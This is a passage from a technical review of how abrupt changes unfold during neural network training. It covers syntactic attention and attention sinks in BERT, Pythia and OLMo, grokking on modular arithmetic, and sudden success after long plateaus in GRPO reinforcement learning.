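An older study of BERT gives the most detailed account of what precedes the rise. In *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023) trained BERT from scratch and tracked how well its attention heads matched the grammar of a sentence. For each grammatical relation, such as that between a verb and its object, they picked the head that most often gave its highest weight to the correct word, and measured how often it did so.

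This score rose abruptly and levelled off. Accuracy on BLiMP then began to rise, and the loss fell steeply through both stages. Chen and colleagues describe the fall in the loss as "consistently spanning 20K-30K timesteps", which could mean that it ran from step 20,000 to step 30,000 or that it lasted 20,000 to 30,000 steps. The first reading seems more likely, because they call another set of BERT runs, whose attention score levelled off within 20,000 steps, "slightly faster". On that reading, the attention structure begins to form near step 20,000 and the grammatical ability follows before step 30,000.

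Each of their steps contains 256 sequences of 512 tokens, or about 131,000 tokens, so the fall takes between 1.3 and 3.9 billion tokens, depending on the reading. Pythia's rise in grammar also fits within 3.9 billion tokens, but BERT's took at least five times as many steps.

To date each onset, Chen and colleagues looked for the sharpest upward bend in the curve instead of a threshold. For a quantity $f$ and a chosen distance $\Delta$, the onset is the step $t$ that maximises

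$$\big[f(t+\Delta)-f(t)\big]-\big[f(t)-f(t-\Delta)\big]$$

The first bracket is the gain over the next $\Delta$ steps and the second is the gain over the previous $\Delta$. This formula returns a step for any curve, even a smooth one, so an onset date isn't evidence that the change was abrupt. Chen and colleagues provide better evidence by replacing accuracy with a continuous measure, the probability of the correct sentence relative to the incorrect one. The rise was still abrupt, so all-or-nothing scoring doesn't explain it. They acknowledge that the jump might disappear with a different architecture or training settings.

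They also tested whether the grammar depends on the attention structure. In some runs, they added a penalty to the loss whenever a head attended strongly to a word's grammatical partner. With the penalty, the attention score never jumped, and BLiMP accuracy after 100,000 steps was 67% instead of 74%. When they applied the penalty for only the first 3,000 steps, the model recovered fully. The structure seems necessary for good grammar, but across 25 BERT models that differed only in their random seed, its strength didn't correlate with how good the grammar was.

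*Language Models Grow Less Humanlike beyond Phase Transition* (Aoyama and Wilcox, 2025) reports the same order in left-to-right models. In three Pythia models with 70 to 410 million parameters, the attention score passed its threshold at about 512 million tokens, or step 256, and BLiMP accuracy rose immediately afterwards. The gap between the two changes was short, since Pythia's next saved checkpoint is step 512.

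Aoyama and Wilcox also trained a two-layer GPT-2-style model, whose attention score rose between 16 and 64 million tokens. The rise came after far fewer tokens than in Pythia, but after far more steps. If each batch held four sequences of 1,024 tokens, as their descriptions suggest, it ran from about step 3,900 to step 15,600. They conclude that the timing depends on the number of updates as well as tokens, which agrees with the effect of batch size on induction heads.

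Most of this is not visible in BERT's public checkpoints. Chen and colleagues examined the MultiBERTs, a set of published BERT runs whose first checkpoint after the start of training is at step 20,000. By then the attention score had already risen and levelled off, and BLiMP accuracy appeared to have risen too, so the checkpoints don't show which change came first.

### Conflicting dates in a small OPT model

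Manna, Snyder and Tabor (2026), in *How Large Language Models Get Stuck*, tried to date the change separately for each of BLiMP's 67 sets. They trained a small model with Meta's OPT architecture on 100 million words and followed it for 30,800 steps. They conclude that its grammar takes shape around steps 5,000 to 7,000, or roughly 160 to 230 million tokens at 32,768 tokens per step.

The evidence for this window is weaker than it looks. Manna and colleagues measured the gap between the model's scores for correct and incorrect sentences, and applied two statistical methods to find when the gap changed. The first picks the checkpoint with the largest difference between the average gap before it and the average gap after it. The second splits the series where the distribution of the gap changes most. The two often disagree by thousands of steps:

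| Sets of pairs, by how the model's preference developed | Number of sets | Average date, first method | Average date, second method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct early and late | 34 | 7,351 | 6,234 |
| Wrong early, correct late | 9 | 20,367 | 6,994 |
| Wrong early and late | 24 | 5,542 | 6,798 |

The second method's averages agree well with each other, but its individual dates take only five values, from step 3,450 to step 9,750. The mean of those five values is 6,630, so choosing among them at random would give similar averages. The attention weights of different layers began to diverge around steps 4,000 to 6,000, which is better evidence for the date. However, the learning rate was set to rise for 32,000 steps, longer than the whole run, and a normal schedule could move the date considerably.

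The last row of the table shows that a model can settle early on the wrong answer. One set of test sentences contrasts "Patrick is irritating to talk to" with the incorrect "Patrick is about to talk to". The model came to prefer the second and didn't later correct this. Manna and colleagues suspect that a model early in training relies mostly on pairs of adjacent words. In a large collection of American English, "is about" is 649 times as common as "is irritating". They reached this explanation by inspecting the test sentences and had not yet checked it against a model that uses only word pairs.

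### Why heads park their attention on the first token

The second slow change is the spread of attention sinks. A head that attends to something specific, such as an earlier copy of the current token, often has no match in the context, but its weights must add up to 1, so they still have to fall on some tokens.

An attention head outputs a weighted sum of vectors called values, one from each position. If the first token's value is close to zero, a head can place 95% of its weight there and add almost nothing to the model's computation. Gu, Pang and colleagues (2024) found in *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* that trained models give the first token a large share of the attention even when its meaning is irrelevant, and that its value is unusually small.

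They tested the explanation by removing the requirement that attention weights add up to 1. In a model with 1 billion parameters, the share of heads acting as sinks fell from 45% to about 2%, while the loss rose only from 3.07 to 3.10.

Gu and colleagues counted a head as a sink if the first token received on average more than 30% of its attention in texts of 64 tokens. In a model with about 60 million parameters, trained on 1 million tokens per step, sinks appeared between steps 1,000 and 2,000. The share of heads that were sinks kept growing and was about 18% at the end of the 20,000-step run.

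### A sharp change in one model and a ramp in two others

Xu measured the same change in Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE, a mixture-of-experts model that uses only some of its parameters for each token. Xu counted a head as a sink if its weight on the first token was at least 30 times its average weight elsewhere. Half of all heads had become sinks by 264 billion tokens in OLMo, 300 billion in Pythia and 419 billion in OLMoE. In OLMo and OLMoE, that is 10 to 20 times as many tokens as the induction circuit took to form.

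Xu describes the change as a sharp transition in OLMo and a gradual ramp in the other two. In OLMo, 7.4% of heads were sinks at step 56,000 and 70.3% at step 126,000, the next checkpoint in the study. In OLMoE, the share was 3.5% at step 5,000, 42.2% at step 25,000 and 50.8% at step 100,000, and it was still creeping up after a million steps. The readings put these limits on the widths:

| Model | Part of the total change | Width in steps | Width in billions of tokens |
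|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 1B | 9% to 87% | Under 70,000 | Under 147 |
| Pythia 1B | 10% to 90% | 35,000 to 142,500 | 73 to 299 |
| OLMoE | 10% to 90% | 90,000 to 195,000 | 377 to 818 |

The evidence for calling OLMo's change "sharp" is weak, because the two checkpoints are 70,000 steps apart, almost half the length of Pythia's entire training run. The sinks could have spread in 500 steps or at a constant rate over all 70,000, and the measurements at these checkpoints would be the same either way. OLMo's change clearly took fewer steps than OLMoE's, but not necessarily fewer than Pythia's.

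OLMoE's share of sink heads rose 39 percentage points in the 20,000 steps after step 5,000, about twice OLMo's average rate per step between its two checkpoints. OLMoE's change took many steps mainly because the last third of the rise was so slow. The clearest difference between the two models is that OLMo's sinks appeared later. It had none at step 25,000, when 42% of OLMoE's heads were already sinks.

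A total can also change gradually while some of its parts change faster. In Pythia, none of the eight heads in layer 4 (counting from 0) was a sink at step 3,000, but seven were at step 10,000. Sinks formed first in the middle layers of all three models and spread outward, but never reached the first two layers.

With one training run per model, we can't tell whether the contrast between OLMo and OLMoE comes from architecture, batch size, or possible differences in training data. Xu attributes it to architecture on the grounds that both models trained on the same data, but Bayazit and colleagues list OLMo's training data as Dolma, a different collection from the one Xu names. OLMoE's batches also contain twice as many tokens as OLMo's.

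Gu and colleagues ran more controlled experiments, changing one setting at a time. A lower learning rate delayed the sinks and left fewer of them, even when the model trained for longer. Sinks disappeared when the model saw too little distinct text, even though the number of steps stayed the same. Raising weight decay, which shrinks the weights during training, from 0 to 0.5 increased the final share of sinks from 15% to 41%.

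The timing and extent of the change therefore depend on choices that vary between developers, and the number of steps it takes in one model is a poor predictor of the number in another. The spread of sinks took at least 90,000 steps in OLMoE, but most of it took fewer than 70,000 in OLMo, and possibly far fewer.

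## Grokking on small tasks

Grokking leaves almost no trace in the training loss, because the network has already fitted its training examples when its test accuracy rises. By contrast, developers can see induction heads form because the training loss they already log shows a visible bump. Researchers have studied grokking mostly in tiny networks that do arithmetic, where they can work out exactly what the network has learned.

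### The standard experiment

The usual task is modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock. On a clock with 113 hours, numbered 0 to 112, 100 plus 20 gives 7. The addition table has 113 × 113 = 12,769 entries. Researchers train a network on a random part of the table, often 30%, and test it on the rest. The network receives each number as an arbitrary symbol, so nothing in the input shows that 20 comes after 19. The network can memorise the training entries, which doesn't help with the others, or learn the rule behind the whole table.

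In the experiment, training accuracy soon reaches 100%. Test accuracy stays near chance, which is below 1%, and climbs to 100% only much later.

Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) first reported this pattern in *Grokking*, using transformers with about 400,000 parameters. Their most extreme run used division instead of addition, with 97 numbers and half the table as training data. Training accuracy was nearly perfect in under 1,000 steps, but test accuracy barely improved until about step 100,000 and was nearly perfect only near step 1,000,000. They trained this run without weight decay to emphasise how late the rise in test accuracy can begin.

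The rise in this run took up to 900,000 steps from first signs to near-perfect accuracy, about nine times as long as the delay before it, though the 10–90% width may be much shorter. People often describe the rise as sudden, and it looks steep on the plot because the step axis is logarithmic. If that axis starts at step 1, those 900,000 steps fill only a sixth of it.

### Delay and width

Most papers on grokking report a single duration that combines the delay before test accuracy rises with the width of the rise. *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (2026), for example, counts the steps from 99% training accuracy to 99% test accuracy, which includes the whole rise. For the division run, that count would be nearly a million steps, about nine tenths of them during the rise. Other papers place the "onset" at 95% test accuracy, when the rise is almost over.

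Few papers give enough readings to work out the width. Mehendale and Chopra (2026), in *Subspace Crystallization in Grokking*, come closest. They trained 15 copies of a small network without attention on addition with 97 numbers. On average, test accuracy was below 5% at step 8,000, was 37% at step 10,000, and reached 95% at step 12,633. Fitting Miller and colleagues' S-shaped curve to the last two readings gives 3% at step 8,000, which agrees with the first reading, and a 10–90% width of about 3,400 steps.

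Other studies give only upper limits on how many steps the transition takes. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer on addition with 113 numbers in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, and its test loss fell between steps 9,400 and 14,000. A transformer in *ExPLAIND* (2025) learned the same task much faster. Kumar and Sankaranarayanan (2026), in *Flat Loss, Evolving Features*, used only 31 numbers and an unusual update rule that moves the weights by a fixed amount at each step.

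| Experiment | Network fits its training data | Test accuracy starts to rise | Test accuracy is high | Length of the rise in steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power and colleagues | Before step 1,000 | About step 100,000 | Near step 1,000,000 | Up to 900,000 |
| Nanda and colleagues | By step 1,400 | About step 9,400 | By step 14,000 | Under 4,600 |
| Mehendale and Chopra, without attention | About step 8,000 | Around step 8,000 | Step 12,633 (95%) | About 3,400 (10–90%) |
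| *ExPLAIND* | About step 800 | After step 800 | Step 1,939 (100%) | Under 1,140 |
| Kumar and Sankaranarayanan | Before step 4,500 | After step 4,500 | Before step 12,000 (90%) | Under 7,500 |

The run with by far the longest delay also has by far the longest rise. This fits Miller and colleagues' finding that test accuracy rises less sharply when its relative delay is longer. The runs in the table differ in many other ways, so their experiments, which changed one setting at a time, are better evidence for the trend.

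The reason for the trend is less clear. In Miller and colleagues' linear model, an answer counts as correct once its error falls below a fixed limit. According to their formulas, the settings that lengthen the delay also make the error shrink more slowly, so it takes longer to fall below the limit. For the network that counts ones in a string of bits, they suggest that two pressures shape the solution, a fast one to fit the data and a slow one towards simplicity. When the general solution forms late, only the slow pressure remains. This explanation can't apply to the linear model, which has no pressure towards simplicity.

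### Memorising, then learning the rule

Nanda and colleagues worked out how their finished network adds. Its training data were 30% of the table, about 3,830 entries, and every step used all of them, so a step and an epoch are the same thing here. The network turned out to use trigonometry:

1. It represents each number $a$ as a point on a circle, at the angle $2\pi k a/113$, where the whole number $k$ is called the frequency.
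2. It combines the sines and cosines of the two angles to get those of their sum. A full turn around the circle changes nothing, so sums above 112 wrap around correctly.
3. For each possible answer $c$, it computes $\cos(2\pi k(a+b-c)/113)$, which is largest when $c$ is correct.

With a single frequency, the right answer scores 1 and the closest wrong answer 0.998. The network used five frequencies, whose waves all peak together only at the right answer. When Nanda and colleagues removed these five frequencies, the network did no better than chance, but removing everything else from its output cut the loss by 70%.

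They then went back to earlier steps of the same run with two progress measures. The restricted loss is the loss when only the five frequencies remain in the output, so it falls as the general circuit becomes good enough to work alone. The excluded loss is the loss on the training data without those frequencies. It is low while the network relies on memory and rises as it comes to depend on the circuit. Together with the ordinary losses, these measures divide the run into three phases:

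- Memorisation, steps 0 to 1,400. The training loss and the excluded loss both fall, and the five frequencies play no part yet.
- Circuit formation, steps 1,400 to 9,400. The excluded loss rises and the restricted loss starts to fall, while the ordinary training and test losses stay flat.
- Cleanup, steps 9,400 to 14,000. The network sheds its memorised solution, and the test loss drops suddenly.

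The internal change therefore began about 8,000 steps before the visible one, which took at most 4,600 steps. The progress measures moved during roughly 85% of the delay, whereas the underlying factors in the toy model of induction heads barely moved for most of its delay.

Weight decay drives the process in this network. The general circuit achieves the same training loss with smaller weights than memorisation does, so shrinking the weights favours the circuit. Without weight decay or a similar pressure, the network never generalised, and the excluded loss didn't rise. Some other networks generalised without weight decay. Power and colleagues' division run used none, and Mehendale and Chopra's networks without attention reached 95% at about the same step with or without it.

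### Warnings before the rise

Nanda and colleagues' measures would be hard to use as a warning during training. They depend on five frequencies that the researchers identified in the finished network, and these frequencies differ between runs. Barez and colleagues point out that researchers typically derive progress measures from the finished network and then apply them to earlier checkpoints. Nanda and colleagues got similar results by computing the excluded loss for all 56 possible frequencies and taking the largest, but this still requires knowing that the network will add by trigonometry.

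Some other measures need less advance knowledge. Kumar and Sankaranarayanan froze the hidden layer at various steps, fitted a new output layer to the training data alone, and tested it on the held-out entries. The refitted network reached 90% accuracy more than 3,000 steps before the original did. The hidden layer already contained the information needed for that accuracy, but the original output layer didn't yet use it well. Training loss varied by less than 8% between steps 4,500 and 12,000, while test accuracy rose from zero to above 90%.

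*Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry* (2026) reports that the curvature of the loss increases sharply 600 to 1,600 steps before the network generalises. Curvature here means how quickly the slope of the loss changes as the weights move away from their usual path.

An early warning of grokking is useful only if it doesn't also appear in networks that never generalise. Mehendale and Chopra tested a measure of how periodic the hidden units are. It rose before test accuracy did, but it also rose in every network that never grokked, so they rejected it as an early warning. Wang (2026), in *Dimensional Criticality at Grokking Across MLPs and Transformers*, simulated how a disturbance spreads among a network's largest gradients and measured how that spread grows with the size of the network. On this measure, runs that grokked separated from the others 100 to 200 epochs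 before test accuracy rose. But the measure compares networks of several sizes, so developers couldn't compute it from a single run.

### Why the rise is abrupt

Part of the abruptness comes from measuring accuracy. An answer counts as correct once its score exceeds that of the best wrong answer, however small the lead. Mehendale and Chopra also measured the lead itself. In their networks without attention, the median lead on test entries was 0.025 at step 11,000, 0.105 at step 12,500, 0.470 at step 20,000 and 0.611 at the end of training. The 10–90% width of the lead's rise was therefore between 7,500 and 39,000 steps, at least twice the 3,400 steps for accuracy.

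Scoring can't be the whole explanation, because Nanda and colleagues also saw a sudden drop in the test loss, which is continuous. They tentatively suggest, as in the product model of induction heads, that the parts of a circuit are of little use without each other, so progress accelerates as the circuit nears completion. Grokking has a second source of acceleration, because the better the general circuit works, the less the network needs its memorised answers and the faster weight decay can remove them.

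Several researchers have proposed that pressure towards a simpler network causes the rise in test accuracy. Mehendale and Chopra tested one version of this in transformers, using effective rank, which is roughly the number of independent directions a weight matrix uses. The rank didn't fall steeply until about 900 steps after test accuracy reached 95%. Forcing a low rank from the start didn't make test accuracy rise sooner, and when they limited the rank of the layer that encodes the input numbers, 15 of 20 runs failed to grok. A falling rank therefore looks like a consequence of grokking.

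### What sets the length of the delay

Kataria (2026), in *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition*, set out to predict when test accuracy reaches 95%. The study covered 384 combinations of settings for small networks without attention, on addition with 113 numbers and division with 97. Of these runs, 28 diverged, 59 didn't reach 95% within 150,000 steps and 297 did. The gap between fitting the training data and reaching 95% ranged from 100 steps to more than 100,000. For the 297 successful runs, the best fit was

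$$T \propto H^{-0.27}\, D^{-2.04}\, \eta^{-0.50}\, \lambda^{-0.64}$$

where $T$ is the step at which test accuracy reaches 95%, $H$ the width of the network, $D$ the fraction of the table in the training data, $\eta$ the learning rate and $\lambda$ the weight decay. Doubling the training data makes $T$ about 4.1 times smaller. Doubling the weight decay makes it 1.6 times smaller, doubling the learning rate 1.4 times, and doubling the width of the network only 1.2 times.

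The formula explains 73% of the variance in the logarithm of $T$, or 82% when it includes interactions between the settings. Kataria also used it to predict runs in which one setting had a value left out of the fit. The typical prediction was off by a factor of 1.4 to 1.6, and one in ten was off by a factor of at least 2.5 to 3.4, depending on the setting.

The amount of data probably has a much larger effect when data are scarce. Under the formula, cutting the data from 30% of the table to 29% increases $T$ by about 7%. In this range, Power and colleagues measured an increase of 40–50% for each percentage point they removed, although their task was different (combining permutations).

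Chance also affects some networks more than others. Kataria's repeated runs typically varied by about 8%. Mehendale and Chopra trained 30 transformers that differed only in their random seed. All memorised the training data within 250 steps, but 29 reached 95% test accuracy between steps 6,500 and 21,000, and one didn't reach it in 25,000 steps.

Kataria's 59 failed runs may only have been slow, so they don't establish Kataria's suggestion that weak weight decay prevents generalisation however long training lasts. Some runs with the weakest weight decay did generalise. *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale* (2026) supports the view that weak weight decay only delays generalisation. In its experiments, holding the overall size of the weights above the value at which the network normally generalises made it generalise later. Some runs appeared never to generalise, but only because training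 ended first.

The size of the weights also suggests a formula for the delay. If weight decay shrinks the weights by a constant fraction per step, then the time to shrink from an initial size $w_0$ to a size $w^*$ at which the network generalises is

$$t \approx \frac{\ln(w_0/w^*)}{\gamma}$$

where $\gamma$ is the rate of shrinkage, as Zhu, Fu and colleagues (2024) write in *Critical Data Size of Language Models from a Grokking Perspective*. Doubling the rate would halve the delay, a stronger effect than Kataria measured. *First-Passage Prediction of Grokking Delay* (2026) calibrated a similar law on a single combination of settings and used it to predict the delay in 26 other runs. The delays varied 41-fold, and the average error was 17.7%, about the same as the variation between repeated runs.

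The formula also explains why large initial weights lengthen the delay. *Grokking vs. Learning* (2025) turned ordinary learning smoothly into grokking by increasing the initial weights, with the same data and architecture. *Omnigrok* (Liu, Michaud and Tegmark, 2022) produced grokking on images, text and molecules, and eliminated it on arithmetic.

### Waiting for a lucky escape

Ersoy and Wiesner (2026), in *Noise-Driven Escape from Metastable Phases explains Grokking in Deep Neural Networks*, propose a different cause of the delay. In their account, the network is stuck in a poor solution, with a barrier of higher loss between it and a better one. Each batch is a random sample of the training data, so the updates are noisy, and eventually the noise pushes the network over the barrier. The noise grows with the learning rate $\eta$ and shrinks with the batch size $B$. The average time to escape,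 $\tau$, should then follow

$$\ln \tau = \ln \tau_0 + c\,\frac{B}{\eta}$$

where $\tau_0$ and $c$ are constants. The delay is very sensitive to both settings. If the barrier makes the escape 10 times slower than $\tau_0$, then doubling the batch size or halving the learning rate makes it 100 times slower.

Ersoy and Wiesner tested this on a three-layer linear network with 170 parameters. The network reached the best solution in about 10 epochs from a random start. When they started it in a poor solution, it stayed there for about 5,500 epochs and then left abruptly. The logarithm of the escape time closely followed the predicted line across a tenfold range of learning rates ($R^2 = 0.991$). They kept the batch size at 64, so they did not test its predicted effect.

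The experiment shows that noise can produce a long delay, but noise is unlikely to cause the delay in the standard experiment. Nanda and colleagues, Kataria, and Mehendale and Chopra all used the entire training set at every step, so their updates had no sampling noise, and their networks still grokked. The progress measures also move steadily, which doesn't look like a delay that ends with a chance fluctuation. Both accounts could be right about different networks. *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon* (Gning and Dohmatob, 2026) shows in an exactly solvable model that distinct mechanisms can produce similar learning curves.

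### Whether grokking is a phase transition

Many papers call grokking a phase transition, a term from physics for changes such as melting. A true phase transition keeps getting sharper as the system grows, while a crossover stays smooth at any size. We can't tell which one occurred from a steep curve for a single network.

Bi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) therefore varied the size of the task in *Grokking as a Falsifiable Finite-Size Transition*. They trained the same transformer on addition tables for 13 primes between 53 and 251, using 10 different fractions of each table and 50 random seeds per combination. A second set of runs used primes up to 397. For each finished network, they calculated the ratio of the variance of its internal activity in the five strongest directions to the variance in all the others. This ratio is high when the network's activity is organised around a few patterns,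 as it is in the trigonometric solution.

The change from a low ratio to a high one became sharper with larger primes. At a true transition, one statistic should have the same value for every prime, and it nearly did when the training data made up about 40% of the table. The ratio also varied most between seeds near that point. Bi and colleagues tested whether the peak of this variation keeps growing with the prime, as in a phase transition, or levels off, as in a crossover. Continued growth fitted better by 16.8 points on the Akaike information criterion, where differences above 10 usually count as strong evidence. But the comparison used only six primes and one simple formula for levelling off. Bi and colleagues also leave open whether the change would be a jump or continuous.

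These results concern how sharply the outcome changes with the amount of training data, not with the number of training steps. They suggest that a difference of a few percentage points in data can determine which kind of network training produces, but the rise within a run could still take 500 steps or 5,000. The 40% boundary may also depend on when training stops, since each run lasted at most 40,000 steps and networks with less data need longer to generalise. Nanda and colleagues' transformer generalised with 30% of the data.

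### Film reviews and large models

Grokking can also occur with natural language, although researchers have to choose training settings specially to produce it. Zhu and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer to classify IMDB film reviews as positive or negative. They made its initial weights ten times larger than usual and kept weight decay low. The network had memorised its 21,072 training reviews by about step 20,000. Test accuracy stayed at the chance level of 50% until about step 350,000, then rose to about 87%.

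Zhu and colleagues call the transition on IMDB more gradual than the one in modular addition, mostly meaning that performance changes more gradually as they add training data. They describe the rise within a run as a "sudden leap" but don't measure how many steps it takes, so the delay before the rise is much better documented than the duration of the rise.

At 128 reviews per batch, 350,000 steps are more than 2,000 passes through the data. Large language models see most of their pretraining text only once or a few times, so they have much less opportunity to memorise it first and find the general rule later. The arithmetic experiments are even further from normal practice, because they often use a weight decay of 1, ten times the value common in pretraining, and a single batch that contains all the data. Zhu and colleagues conjecture, but haven't tested, that large models also grok, but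 too quickly for anyone to notice.

Nanda and colleagues' experiments with unlimited data are a better guide to how many steps a transition takes. They trained small transformers to add five-digit numbers, with new examples at every step. Training loss and test loss fell together, so there was no grokking. But the loss still dropped in distinct stages as the network learned different digits of the answer, with one drop starting near step 150 and another near step 270. On sequences with repeated parts, the loss dropped sharply when induction heads formed. When they limited the training data to 700 additions or 512 sequences, a gap between training and test performance appeared.

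Scarce data therefore seem to cause the gap between the two curves, but not the abruptness. In pretraining, where data are plentiful, abrupt changes should show up in the training loss as well as in tests if they are large enough. In the addition experiment, for example, the drop near step 270 was not visible in the average loss because it overlapped with the end of the earlier drop. It was visible only in the loss for that digit. A long hidden delay is more plausible when developers train for many passes on a small data set, as they sometimes do in fine-tuning. Some researchers also use "grokking" for sudden success in reinforcement learning, where the training reward stays flat during the delay.

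The arithmetic experiments show that a network can change steadily for thousands of steps while its training loss, test loss and test accuracy all stay flat. Detecting such a change in a large model is a separate problem. Nanda and colleagues needed a lot of manual work to understand one circuit in a network that does a single task, and they still couldn't predict when test accuracy would rise.

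## Sudden success in reinforcement learning after a long plateau

In reinforcement learning, a language model can fail at a task for hundreds of steps and then master it in far fewer. The model learns from its own scored attempts, so it has almost nothing to learn from while all of them fail. Some researchers call this pattern grokking, although the delay has a different cause when networks learn addition tables.

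### How GRPO works

Most of the experiments use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), an algorithm that the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in 2024 and used to train its R1 reasoning model. One step works as follows:

1. The model writes several rollouts for each prompt in the batch.
2. A program scores each rollout, often with 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else.
3. The training program compares each rollout with the others for the same prompt. It subtracts the group's average reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. The result is the rollout's advantage.
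4. The update makes rollouts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

For pass/fail scores, the advantage depends only on the share $p$ of rollouts that succeed, as Mroueh (2025) shows in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*:

$$A_{\text{success}} = \sqrt{\frac{1-p}{p}}, \qquad A_{\text{failure}} = -\sqrt{\frac{p}{1-p}}$$

If one rollout in a group of 16 succeeds, it gets an advantage of 3.87 and each failure gets −0.26, so a rare success has a strong effect on the update. But if all 16 fail, or all 16 succeed, every reward equals the average and every advantage is zero, so the group contributes nothing.

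Mroueh also derives a formula for how the success rate changes from one round of an idealised GRPO to the next. Each round multiplies the original model's probability of each output by a factor that depends on the reward, so the method works only if the original success rate is above zero. Real language models give almost every output some tiny probability, so in practice progress depends on whether any sampled rollout succeeds.

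### Puzzles the model could not solve

The main case comes from *RL Grokking Recipe* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2025), which adapts Manufactoria, a 2010 browser game where the player builds factories that accept or reject robots carrying strips of coloured tape. The researchers invented a small programming language for describing the factories, so no model could have seen solutions in pretraining. In the main set of puzzles, the program must accept a robot only if its tape contains a given pattern, such as green-green-red-blue-blue. The program can remove a colour from the front of the tape, add one to the end, and branch on the colour it finds.

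Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a model with 4 billion parameters, solved none of these puzzles in 128 attempts at each. If the test covered all 100 held-out puzzles, the model failed 12,800 times. Its average success rate was then probably below about 0.02%, but may not have been zero.

Sun and colleagues then trained the model with 48 puzzles per step and 16 rollouts per puzzle, and compared three kinds of reward:

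- With a reward only for programs that passed every test case, the model made no progress.
- With partial credit for the share of test cases passed, the reward rose at first but levelled off after about 100 steps. Fewer than 0.01% of programs passed every test.
- With partial credit as a warm-up and then the all-or-nothing reward, full success stayed below 1% for about 450 more steps. It then jumped, and the model ended up solving nearly 100% of the puzzles.

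During those 450 steps, the model saw each of the 742 training puzzles about 29 times. Partial credit probably levels off because poor programs can earn a lot of it. For example, a program that rejects every robot passes every test in which the tape lacks the pattern.

Partial credit helps only if it is available from the start. In *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?* (Prakash and Buvanesh, 2025), a model with 1.5 billion parameters had to find a path through a star-shaped graph with ten branches of ten nodes each. It never succeeded, even with three methods meant to help with rare rewards. One of them, VinePPO, gives each step of an answer credit for how much it raises the success rate of rollouts that continue from that step. If every rollout fails, every step gets zero credit.

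Adding easier graphs with five branches of five nodes solved the problem, without any change to the algorithm. Graphs with two branches of five nodes, or five branches of two, didn't help. With the two-branch graphs, the model often learned to try only two branches before answering. Similarly, when Sun and colleagues replaced the warm-up with easier puzzles, practice on other pattern-matching puzzles led to success, but practice on equally hard puzzles about comparing numbers didn't.

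### How many steps the jump takes

Sun and colleagues call the jump sudden but don't state how many steps it took. Their closest estimate is for a different task, in which the same model wrote programs that simulate bouncing balls. The share of fully correct programs stayed near zero for a long time, then jumped to 0.7 around step 200 of a 300-step run. If the rise began near step 200, it took under 100 steps. The model could already solve a few of these tasks before training, so it needed no warm-up.

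The pattern also appeared with Nemotron-14B, a larger model from a different family, on the original puzzles, and with Qwen3-4B on the related pattern-matching puzzles. Qwen3-4B's performance on the pattern-matching puzzles later collapsed as training continued. Without a warm-up, it improved only slowly on them, with occasional setbacks, so the rise is not always abrupt even for the same model and task.

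The delay and the width can also move in opposite directions. Sun and colleagues saved successful rollouts and reused them when the same puzzle came up again. With this change, the rise began earlier but was slower. They suggest that the reused rollouts were less suitable for training because they came from older versions of the model.

Each run took about three days per 1,000 steps on 16 graphics processors. The 450-step plateau therefore lasted about 32 hours, and a rise of 20 steps would last about an hour and a half.

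One reason to expect a short rise is that success increases the amount of useful data. The table shows how many of the 48 groups in a step give any signal, assuming that all puzzles are equally hard:

| Success rate | Successful rollouts per step | Groups with a signal |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| 0.1% | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 1% | 8 | 7 |
| 10% | 77 | 39 |
| 50% | 384 | 48 |

Suppose that success on every puzzle depends on one shared strategy, and that each update changes the log-odds of using it in proportion to the average GRPO signal. At low success rates, each tenfold increase then takes about a tenth as many steps as the one before. If the rate takes 400 steps to go from 0.1% to 1%, it takes about 50 more to reach 10% and another 20 to reach 90%. This example only illustrates the acceleration and can't be used to fill in the missing transition width, because real strategies have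 several parts and common optimisers rescale the updates, which weakens the acceleration.

### A theorem on mixed task lengths

Huang, Wen and colleagues (2026) proved in *On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics* that a long plateau followed by a quick rise must occur in a simplified setting. The task is to apply a sequence of operations to a starting state and report the final state. Training mixes equal shares of sequences of several lengths, each $R$ times the previous length.

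The proof makes strong assumptions. The model is a one-layer transformer that already performs any single operation almost perfectly. Training changes only its attention, which has to select the right operation at each point in the sequence. The model receives a reward only for a correct final state, and the operations are chosen so that a wrong sequence almost never produces that state. The training algorithm is REINFORCE, a simpler relative of GRPO, and it uses the exact average update instead of an estimate from a few rollouts. The ratio $R$ also has to grow without limit as the number of possible states, $d$, grows.

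The plateau runs from 99% success on one length to 1% success on the next. The rise runs from 1% to 99% on that next length. Apart from constants and logarithmic factors, the theorem gives

$$T_{\text{plateau}} \approx \frac{L_{\max}}{\eta}\, d^{\,C-1}, \qquad T_{\text{rise}} \lesssim \frac{L_{\max}}{\eta}\, L_{\text{next}}$$

Here $L_{\max}$ is the longest length in the mixture, $\eta$ is the learning rate and $L_{\text{next}}$ is the length that the model is about to learn. $C$ measures how strongly the model's existing skill favours the right result of a single operation, and is also the shortest length in the mixture. The plateau is therefore at least about $d^{\,C-1}/L_{\text{next}}$ times as long as the rise. The learning rate cancels out of this ratio, so lowering it lengthens the plateau and the rise by the same factor. If $C$ is 3, doubling the number of states $d$ makes the minimum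 ratio four times larger.

The explanation rests on the signal that each length contributes. For a task with $L$ operations, it is proportional to

$$\Delta^L(1-\Delta)$$

where $\Delta$ is roughly the probability of getting a single operation right. The first factor behaves like whole-answer accuracy when every token has to be right, so long tasks contribute almost nothing at first. With 35 operations, it is only 2.5% even when $\Delta$ is 0.9. The second factor means that short tasks contribute very little once the model has mastered them. During the plateau, this small remainder is the only thing that improves the attention, and its size determines how long the plateau lasts.

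If $R$ stays moderate, the next length starts to provide signal before the previous one stops. The theorem for this case shows that the plateau is shorter by a factor of at least about $d^{\,C^2/(C+R)}$, so the model can move from one length to the next without a long wait.

Huang and colleagues tested the prediction on a small network and on language models that learned to multiply. In the small network, task lengths of 5, 15 and 45 gave steady progress. With lengths of 5 and 35, performance on the longer task stayed near zero until training ended, which supports the predicted plateau but not the rise that was expected to follow it.

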